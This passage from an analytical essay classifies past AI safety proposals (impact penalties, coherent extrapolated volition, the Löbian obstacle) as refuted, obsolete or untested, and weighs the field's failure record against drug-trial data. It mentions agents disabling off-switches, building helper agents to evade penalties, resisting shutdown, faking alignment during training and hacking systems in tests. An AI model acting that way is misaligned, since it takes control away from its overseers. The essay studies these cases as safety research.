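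The vase test exposed a flaw in earlier measures, which compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken, so an agent could rescue the vase, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

But comparing an action with doing nothing for one step misses delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 250 points if the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now secures all 250. Doing nothing now leaves time to disable it on the next step, which is worth 249, so the penalty reflects a difference of 1 point instead of 250. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error disabled its switch for this reason. The version that passed had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead,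 so slower effects could still go unpenalized.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. It concluded that AUP and similar measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to worlds as large as SafeLife's. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal for each. A small network derived these goals from random exploration.

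On two of the tasks, AUP earned at least as much reward as an ordinary learner and caused 72% and 61% fewer side effects. On a third task it caused about a quarter fewer, and on a fourth it caused 37% fewer but earned less reward. A crude penalty for any change from the starting position caused fewer side effects than AUP on both of these last two tasks, though it usually earned nothing in the task where patterns kept appearing at random. With a high enough λ, the AUP agent stopped moving. These were fair trials because AUP could have failed them, but the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on.

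In 2019 Armstrong described a loophole in which an agent builds a second agent to do its work and then limits itself so that its own scores barely change. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a related objection, that AUP protects the agent's own options and not those of the people it affects. For example, a robot can lock somebody out of a building while keeping a key. Protecting the agent's options does often protect other people's, because a robot that breaks a machine usually cannot use it either.

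Turner moved on to other research, but later papers use parts of the method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same moment-by-moment comparison with doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty grows as an action's scores move further from those of a cautious default.

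Overman and Bayati also provide a way to choose λ, which the original left to guesswork. After each action, they raise λ if something went wrong and lower it slightly if nothing did. With a target failure rate of 5%, each failure raises λ by 0.95 of a step and each success lowers it by 0.05 of a step, so the changes cancel out when one action in twenty fails. They proved that the long-run failure rate approaches the target. In their tests, weaker overseers kept the failure rate of a stronger coding agent with harmful aims close to the target. Because λ rises only after a failure, the method cannot protect against a failure that kills everyone.

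Simpler penalties also work to some extent for language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for one team at the expense of an absent team. Penalising harm to the absent team reduced the rate of harm on favours that were traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. This penalty requires specifying the harm in advance, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

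Commercial tools use an even simpler form of the idea. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a widely used protocol that lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. It also describes a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The markings are advisory, so they protect a user's files only if the agent follows them, but nobody has to calculate an impact penalty.

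### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described what a superintelligent AI should do with its power. In its starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense he wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would work out in the same way what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where these wishes agree.

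In Yudkowsky's scheme, a strong and settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a confused preference of 60%, so agreement would not be a majority vote. It should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The result could be an instruction to replace the whole scheme or shut it down. But the essay uses the phrase "something complicated" for the step that turns facts about Fred's brain into a statement of what he would want.

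In the diamond example, someone can test the claim by telling Fred where the diamond is and seeing whether he changes his mind. The cases the proposal exists to handle can't be tested this way, because Yudkowsky allows for conclusions that people today would find incomprehensible and so could not confirm. If one program outputs that humanity would want to abolish ageing and another outputs that it would not, the essay gives no way to tell which is wrong. Yudkowsky recognised the gap, and joked that he could give the same name to a program that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves. He also wrote that the problems he was still working on might be "impossible or ill-defined".

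A common objection to coherent extrapolated volition is that human values may not converge, however much people learn. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this among the main problems. If values didn't converge, the proposal would be useless but not refuted, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop safely if people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic. Without a design, nobody can check whether it would do so.

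Yudkowsky called his essay on the proposal obsolete because he had mixed up two purposes: a first step from which humanity could choose something better, and a pleasant world to live in. He had not given up the idea, although the wiki also reports that he considered the proposal itself obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still presents it as a goal to give a very advanced AI, if its makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets.

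The procedure stops at question 1 because the proposal was never specified. Researchers could still specify small parts of it. For example, they could have a language model predict how people's views on a policy would change after a month of study, and then have those people study it for a month. That would test small extrapolations, whose results people can still judge.

### The Löbian obstacle

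Some early researchers expected an advanced AI to rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the AI's goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving a million rewrites. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore studied agents that take an action only after proving, in a formal system of logic, that it is safe.

Suppose this agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions, so it has to prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. Since both agents use the same system of logic, the system would have to prove its own reliability. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that this is impossible. A system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. A system that proved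 this about every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

Under the Löbian obstacle, the agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system of logic, but that successor can only approve one whose logic is weaker still. If the original agent's logic allows five such steps, the line of successors ends after five generations.

Löb's theorem rules out one natural way of building a self-trusting agent, but nobody had claimed that a particular AI would be safe because it was built that way, so there is no safety proposal to refute. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested some ways around the obstacle, which come closer to being proposals because each describes an agent that can approve its successors. But the purpose of the work was to find out what justified self-trust would consist of, much as Soares and Fallenstein hoped that idealised agents would clarify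 general intelligence.

Research on the question continues. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. The paper sketches results on this kind of trust for agents that maximise expected utility. It is unclear whether these results help with language models, since developers choose between versions of a model by testing them, and neither the developers nor the models prove anything about the next version.

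### The results side by side

| Proposal | Claim | Needed feature | Strongest objection | Grade of trial | Label | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizers | Harm is at most 1/q times the base rate | A trusted base distribution | A learned base allows things people would never do | Small trained network, mixed results | Absorbed, without the trusted base | A base model that asks for help when unsure |
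| Attainable utility preservation | The agent avoids side effects that nobody listed | Estimates of what the agent could achieve | A second agent can do the damage | Small trained network, mixed results | Partly absorbed | A trial in which the agent can build helpers |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The AI does what people would want on reflection | A method of extrapolating wishes | The method is missing | Prose | Never specified | A method with checkable predictions |
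| Self-trusting agents | None about a particular system | Agents that reason about their successors | Few results apply to trained networks | Formal statement | Not a proposal | A design that uses the theory |
| Utility indifference (2010) | The chosen event doesn't affect the agent's decisions | An editable utility function | A self-rewriting agent may undermine it | Formal statement | Obsolete and untested | A trial on an agent with explicit utilities |
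| Counterfactual oracle | The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers | Reward only for erased answers | A trained network may not pursue reward | Toy simulation without manipulation | Untested | Training with and without erasure |
| Off-switch game | An uncertain robot defers to a reliable person | A sound prior over human values | It gives no protection if the prior is wrong | Formal statement | Not abandoned | A trained robot that treats orders as evidence |

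### Overlapping labels and missing ones

Refuted, obsolete and untested are answers to different questions, so several can apply to one proposal, as they do to Armstrong's 2010 correction. Holtman's factory agent is obsolete too, but it is not untested in the strict sense, because it was run in simulations that it could have failed.

Some proposals fit none of the three labels. Quantilizers and AUP have had real trials, nobody has disproved their more modest claims, and current systems can supply most of what they need. Researchers mostly stopped developing them under their original names because the results were mixed and related methods were easier to use.

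"Absorbed" describes part of what happened to these proposals, but it refers to their use, not their safety. The clearest case is reward learning from ratings, which developers deployed without a proof of safety. A proposal's guarantee usually depends on a condition, and developers can adopt the mechanism without meeting that condition. Best-of-n sampling, for example, dropped the requirement for a trusted distribution.

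The label also does not show where the practice came from. Carey reports that other researchers independently rediscovered quantilization while working on planning, and drift penalties have a separate history in ordinary reinforcement learning. Question 5 requires only that the mechanism be the same, so a historian giving credit would need a stricter test.

The label "never specified" is easy to overuse, because most new ideas begin as prose. Irving and colleagues' claim about lying was vague until they attached it to a game with rules. The label fits when an idea's central gap remains after years of discussion, as it has for coherent extrapolated volition.

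### Where informed people would disagree

Some alignment researchers regard quantilizers as a dead end and would answer yes to question 2. One argument is that an AI designed to make only a few trillion paperclips, rather than as many as possible, may still come into conflict with people who would switch it off. Another is that choosing from the top 1% of actions amounts to about 6.6 bits of control over the outcome, which will not reassure anyone who thinks a superintelligence could do harm through a few bits of output.

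Neither argument affects the 1/q bound. If people almost never start such conflicts, a quantilizer based on their actions seldom will either. But the critics are right that the top 1% of human plans contains nothing far beyond human ability. Getting a superhuman plan requires a much smaller q or a less familiar base, and either change weakens the guarantee. Whether quantilizers count as a failure therefore depends on whether their purpose was to make modest systems safer or superhuman ones safe.

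People disagree about AUP in a similar way. Armstrong's second agent refutes the claim that the penalty always prevents large effects, but not the claim Turner and his colleagues tested, that the penalty reduces side effects in worlds where the agent cannot build helpers. Coding agents can start other programs, so a critic could reasonably call AUP obsolete for them.

A defender of coherent extrapolated volition could object to putting it through the procedure, on the grounds that it describes a goal and was not meant to supply a design. Yudkowsky compared the essay to explaining why someone wants to fly to London, as opposed to explaining a Boeing 747. But he also wrote that the first step needs to be "well-defined in an engineering sense", and his description does not meet that standard.

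People would also disagree about how to classify work on the Löbian obstacle. An engineer might call it obsolete because nobody builds agents that act only on proof. Demski and his co-authors would presumably call it unfinished, since they are still extending it to other kinds of agent. The engineer is right about the proof-based agents of 2013, but the question of when a system should trust its successor arises however that system reasons.

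## What the classification changes in judging the field's record

The long list of abandoned proposals can look like bad news for the ones people are working on now. The reasoning behind that impression is an induction:

1. Most earlier proposals for making advanced AI safe failed.
2. Present proposals resemble the earlier ones.
3. So present proposals will probably fail too.

Researchers drop some proposals that nobody has refuted, so the number dropped may be much larger than the number that failed. People usually support premise 1 by citing the number dropped.

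### Laudan's induction about science

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar induction for decades. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan attacked the idea that a theory's success is a good reason to think it at least roughly true. He listed a dozen once-successful theories that described things that don't exist. Physicians explained illness by an imbalance of four humours, chemists explained burning by the release of phlogiston, and physicists thought that light travelled through an ether. One ether theory led to the surprising prediction that the shadow of a disc would have a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found the spot.

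Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms still seem to refer to something, there were half a dozen whose terms do not. If the same ratio holds now, a successful theory has about a one in seven chance of being true.

Peter Lewis, in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy* (2001), replied that the argument fails even if Laudan's history is correct. Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004), explained the mistake with a medical test. The test detects every case of the disease and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, about 51 in a thousand test positive, and only one of them is ill. Most positive results are wrong because the disease is rare, even though the test is fairly good.

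The same could be true of theories. Suppose that true theories always succeed and false ones succeed one time in ten. If scientists in the past came up with 1 true theory and 60 false ones, 7 theories succeeded and 6 of those were false, which matches Laudan's ratio. If scientists now come up with 30 true theories and 30 false ones, 33 succeed and 30 of those are true. Success is an equally good test in both periods, but a larger share of the theories tested in the second period are true.

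Nobody knows what proportion of present theories are true, so this reply doesn't show that science is in good shape. Magnus and Callender conclude that people should stop arguing about successful theories in general and look at the evidence for particular claims, such as the existence of atoms. Others think Laudan's argument survives. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, argues that Lewis overlooked the argument's purpose and that its opponents should go back to disputing its premises. Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, also rejects the charge of fallacy.

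The induction about AI safety is weaker than Laudan's in one respect, because most of the old safety proposals never had a success. The theories Laudan cited had succeeded before scientists rejected them, so they show that success can mislead. The nearest parallel in AI safety is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots useful and later turned out to reward flattery, but a single case can't support a ratio like Laudan's.

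Lewis's reply also applies here. In 2010, researchers had no advanced systems to test their ideas on, so they couldn't easily weed out the bad ones. Researchers can now test many ideas on a real model within weeks. Proposals that survive such tests may be better than the old ones, but nobody has measured how much better, so optimists can't take the improvement for granted either.

### Counting 24 invented proposals

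The labels change premise 1 a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose researchers made 24 proposals, of which 4 held up in tests, 5 were refuted by critics, 8 are obsolete and 7 are untested. Each proposal has only one label here, although a real one can have two.

| Way of counting | Failures | Out of | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dropped proposal counts as a failure | 20 | 24 | 83% |
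| Only proposals that somebody judged on merit count | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| All 15 obsolete and untested proposals would have worked | 5 | 24 | 21% |
| None of those 15 would have worked | 20 | 24 | 83% |

Premise 1 in its usual form uses the first row, which gives the same answer as the last row. Counting every dropped proposal as a failure therefore amounts to assuming that all 15 unjudged proposals were bad. The evidence in the example is consistent with any figure from 21% to 83%.

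The 56% figure uses only the nine proposals with a verdict. It would be a fair estimate for all 24 if those nine were a random sample, but they are not, because failures are easier to record than successes. A critic with a good proof can refute a precise proposal in an afternoon, but to show that a proposal holds up, somebody has to build a system and try to break it, which may take years.

Suppose that 16 of the 24 proposals would have worked and 8 would not. Critics refute 5 of the 8, and only 4 of the 16 get a proper trial. The record then shows 5 failures among 9 verdicts, or 56%, although the true failure rate is 8 in 24, or 33%.

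Selection can also make the record look too good. Researchers prefer to test ideas they expect to work, and companies prefer ideas that improve their products. If only 4 of the 24 would have worked and researchers recognised and tested all 4, the record would again show 4 successes and 5 refutations, but the true failure rate would be 83%. Since the counts are the same in both cases, someone would have to find out why some proposals were tested and others were not to tell the cases apart.

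The verdict "held up" is also provisional. A method that works on current models may fail on more capable ones. If one of the four proposals that held up later failed this way, the failure rate among judged proposals would rise from 56% to 67%.

### How closely present proposals resemble the old ones

A refuted proposal is evidence against a present one if the present one has the same flaw. Hibbard's 2001 design, for example, would have given an AI an incentive to alter people. Developers who train chatbots on users' approval give them a similar incentive, so his mistake is still relevant even though nobody is building his machine.

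An obsolete proposal provides less evidence about whether present designs work, because designs for present systems have to work differently. An untested proposal has no result to apply to present designs.

The claims have changed too. Many early authors sought one method that would make an AI safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a shift towards "defense-in-depth", in which developers combine several protections and expect each to fail sometimes. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a researcher's blog essay, also denies that alignment lacks only "one clever idea". It calls for ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and instruction-following. A method that catches nine out of ten dangerous actions would have failed as a complete solution but could succeed as one layer of protection. This change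 weakens premise 2, but it also means that a success counts for less than it would have in 2010.

### Drug companies record why they stop

Drug development also has a high failure rate, but researchers there often know why a drug failed. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2016) tracked 640 drugs that entered their decisive trials between 1998 and 2008 and found that 344 had failed by 2015. Of those, 195 did not work well enough, 59 were not safe enough, and companies stopped developing 74 for commercial reasons.

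Other studies found a similar pattern. *Phase II failures* covers mid-stage trials between 2008 and 2010, and *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* reports an analysis of failures between 2013 and 2015.

| Failures | Number analysed | Efficacy | Safety | Strategic or commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-stage, trials begun 1998–2008 | 344 | 57% | 17% | 22% |
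| Mid-stage, 2008–2010 | 87 | 51% | 19% | 29% |
| Mid-stage and later, 2013–2015 | 174 | 52% | 24% | 21% |

Between 70% and 76% of these failures were due to problems with the drug itself. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 synthesis of 17 publications with data from a longer period (1963 to 2016), also found that biological reasons were the leading cause of failure.

The remaining failures are the ones that most resemble untested proposals. In the 2008–2010 data, companies stopped 25 drugs for strategic reasons, and 16 of those acted on a target in the body that researchers had already validated. Counting these 16 as evidence that the underlying biology was wrong would be the same mistake as counting every dropped safety proposal as a failure.

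A recorded reason also helps people decide what to try again. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* examined 312 discontinued trials in mainland China and found that 90 had restarted. Protocol problems had stopped 13.1% of all the discontinued trials but 31.1% of those that restarted. This makes sense because a sponsor can rewrite a protocol but can't make an ineffective drug work. Safety researchers could likewise look for proposals to restart among those recorded as having stalled for lack of a suitable model.

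The medical record has gaps. Companies published the decisive results for only 40% of the 344 failed drugs, and *Determinants of clinical trial failure in multiple sclerosis* found no stated reason for 20 of 71 failed trials. The stated reasons come from sponsors, who may prefer to say they dropped a disappointing drug because of a change in strategy. This record is still far better than the one in AI safety, where nobody has to register a proposal or explain why they abandoned it.

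But the medical percentages don't apply to AI safety. A drug that fails in a late trial has already passed tests in the laboratory and in people. Researchers abandoned most of the old safety proposals before anyone had tried them on a trained network, so the share abandoned for reasons unrelated to merit may be much larger.

### Three readings of the record

Yudkowsky and MIRI think the failures show that the problem is very hard. Their argument relies mainly on refuted proposals, especially those that failed under favourable assumptions. According to *What just happened?*, Soares wrote in 2015 that MIRI was looking for what people couldn't solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". That year's shutdown formula, for example, failed even on the assumption that engineers could read and edit the agent's goals. If researchers can't solve the problem under those conditions, it should be even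 harder with a network whose goals nobody can read.

Yudkowsky gave another reason for pessimism in a 2022 list. He argued that researchers in other fields can learn from their failures, but people have to align the first dangerously capable AI on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes the related complaint that most people who build AI have given up on understanding minds.

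Failures on the old version of the problem show that the new one is hard only if the old version was easier in every important respect. The agent's goal was easier to read in the old version but harder to supply, because somebody had to write it down completely, whereas a language model learns much of what people want from its training text. The refuted designs are therefore good evidence about flaws they share with trained networks, such as an incentive to alter the people who provide the reward, but weaker evidence about how hard alignment is in general.

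Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner conclude almost the opposite. They think that much of the old theory doesn't describe trained networks, and that much of the case for alarm depended on that theory. Their view relies on classifying the theory as obsolete. Pope set out his disagreements in 2023 in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Later that year, he and Belrose argued that AI is easier to control than people because developers can inspect and change every weight in a network and choose everything it learns from.

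In 2024, Belrose and Pope criticised a counting argument for expecting AI systems to deceive their developers. According to the argument, a system will probably fake good behaviour during training, because many different goals would lead it to fake and only a few would make its good behaviour sincere. Belrose and Pope replied that, by similar reasoning, neural networks should fail on new data, because far more of the possible networks that fit the training data get new cases wrong than get them right. Yet training usually produces a network that does well on new cases. Counting the possibilities therefore doesn't help unless we know which ones training favours.

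That is a strong reply to the counting argument, but the failure of an argument for danger doesn't show that the systems are safe. Some problems remain after a theory becomes obsolete, as the continuing resistance to shutdown shows. We can also inspect a weight without knowing what it does. And Belrose and Pope were writing before the hacking incidents of 2026, when AI agents that also lacked an explicit utility function broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Turner, who had proved theorems about power-seeking, still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects.

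These two camps still disagree. A reader of *How hard a problem is alignment?*, an essay from early 2026, praised it as a step towards reconciling Yudkowsky's "stark pessimism" with the properties of current AI that make others "guardedly optimistic".

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo says he thinks the field dropped good lines of research for bad reasons, and he blames the pull of money, prestige and power. His view depends on classifying that research as "untested". In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million and MIRI $3.75 million. Its staff said they did not give MIRI more partly because few AI researchers supported its approach. Ngo considers this a poor reason, because most AI researchers did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously.

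Ngo also thinks people wrote off the old theory too soon because they had only one use for it in mind. In his view, both MIRI and Christiano valued an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch. But researchers could also use that understanding to align a neural network that somebody else had built without it. If he is right, the theory is not obsolete, even if the designs that came out of it are. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, quotes his warning that the field is repeating its mistakes, for instance by doing "alignment research" that closely resembles work to make AI more capable.

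Ngo's history is a reason to treat the neglect of these ideas as weaker evidence against them. It can't show that the ideas are good, because people can abandon a bad idea for a bad reason. Ngo now works on this kind of theory, so he has a stake in the answer. The most convincing support for his view would be a result about trained networks that nobody could have reached without the old theory.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different proposals. A formula can be refuted while one design is obsolete and another deserves a trial. The disagreement is about which group is most informative about current AI, and counting the proposals in each group can't settle that.

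### Objections to the sorting

Critics may say that separating obsolete proposals from refuted ones is too generous, because obsolescence reflects a failure of forecasting. The early authors wanted to make advanced AI safe, but they guessed wrong about what it would be like, and a safety measure designed for a system that nobody builds doesn't protect anyone.

Becoming obsolete is also a failure, but it has different lessons from being refuted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a present proposal has a 60% chance of working on the systems it was designed for, and that there is a 70% chance companies will still be building such systems when the proposal is needed. The chance that it helps is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. Refuted proposals from the past are evidence about the 60%, and obsolete ones are evidence about the 70%. Someone who combines them into one failure rate can't tell whether the proposal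 needs a better design or needs to depend less on the details of today's models.

The distinction matters for present work because many current methods rely on features of today's models that could disappear. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would be useless if developers switched to models that reason without words. Some of the field's forecasts were good, however. Ngo credits Christiano with predicting that AI would improve gradually rather than in one sudden leap, and that developers could get close to AGI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. The record of obsolete designs is therefore a reason to check whose forecast a proposal depends on.

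People may also choose whichever label suits them. A critic of MIRI can call a design refuted while a supporter calls it untested, each picking a version of the claim that fits the label. Drug development has the same difficulty. *Drug repurposing*, a review of why companies shelve drugs, describes a cancer drug called Thymitaq that was "clearly active" but not enough better than other treatments to justify the investment. The review lists this as a problem of efficacy, but calling it a business decision would be just as natural.

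Writing down the exact claim before choosing a label removes some of this freedom. To show how much remains, two people with different sympathies can sort the proposals separately and report where they disagree. Suppose they disagree about six of the 24 proposals in the example. If three of these move from obsolete to refuted, the failure rate among proposals judged on merit rises to 8 in 12, or 67%. If the other three move from refuted to obsolete instead, it falls to 2 in 6, or 33%. That range is wide, but reporting it shows how much the result depends on judgement, which a single figure would hide.

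More fundamentally, the result depends on what one counts as a proposal. Utility indifference could count as one proposal or seven, since the earlier table listed seven versions and related designs. Critics have refuted one of the seven. Magnus and Callender raise the same difficulty for science when they ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. They doubt that there is any neutral way to count.

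Medical figures can all be correct and still point to different reasons for failure, depending on what they count. When researchers count drugs, most failures are due to the drug itself. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* counted trials instead, and 68% of its 905 terminated trials had stopped for reasons other than their own scientific data. The most common reason was that too few patients joined, which ended 39% of all the terminated trials. The reasons also vary with the type of sponsor. In *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials*, companies had stopped 20 trials for scientific reasons, 19 for business reasons and 18 for logistical ones, whereas other funders had stopped 39 for logistical reasons and only 9 for scientific ones.

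This objection succeeds against any overall failure rate for AI safety proposals, including the rates in the invented example, but not against narrower comparisons. Someone assessing a method that trains a model on a weaker judge's approval can look at what happened when other researchers did the same. Kenton and colleagues' results on reward hacking are better evidence about that method than the outcomes of 24 assorted proposals.

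Drug researchers have made narrower comparisons of this kind on a large scale. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used a language-processing program to sort the stated reasons for 28,561 stopped trials. Trials without strong genetic evidence for the idea behind the treatment were more likely to stop for lack of efficacy. A company can check for such evidence before it starts a trial. AI safety has too few recorded trials for an analysis like this, so its narrow comparisons will often rest on two or three cases and can't yield a reliable percentage.

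### Proposals that could fail together

Even a correct failure rate for single proposals could mislead people about the risk they face if the proposals tend to fail together. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safety methods, each with a 10% chance of failing, where a disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten methods fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one method.

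Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose each method has a 10% chance of failing, including a 5% chance of some condition that defeats all ten at once, and that the methods otherwise fail independently. The chance of disaster is then about 5%, so adding nine methods to the first has only halved the risk.

Dung and Mai compared seven current methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, to see how much the methods overlap. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version that uses AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. These three share almost all their failure conditions. For example, all of them could fail if a model pretended to be aligned early in its training, if judging an answer were about as hard as producing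 it, or if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations.

The methods with different weaknesses have other drawbacks. Bengio's Scientist AI avoids most of the seven conditions, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies may not adopt it. They also like combining debate with representation engineering, a technique for finding and changing the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering avoids several of debate's weaknesses. But both could fail if training generalises badly, a danger they find in every method except Scientist AI.

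Their comparison, which they call exploratory, is based on reasoned judgements rather than measurements. They wrote that nobody had built debate into a highly capable general model, but Kenton and colleagues have since used it to train one, so some of the comparison is already open to revision. The main point doesn't depend on these details. If three methods share nearly all their weaknesses, their success in trials under the same easy conditions doesn't provide three independent reasons for confidence.

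The same reasoning applies to the past. The eight obsolete proposals in the invented example could all have become obsolete because companies turned to trained networks without explicit utility functions. That single event would be much weaker evidence of a general tendency to fail than eight unrelated failures. Refuted proposals can also share a cause, if they all contain the same mistake.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a slightly more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as other methods. They also suggest keeping methods in reserve in case conditions change. For example, developers could turn to Thornley's training for agents that don't resist shutdown if resistance becomes a serious problem. An abandoned proposal could also be kept in reserve if its weaknesses differ from those of current methods, but someone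 would have to test it before developers needed it.
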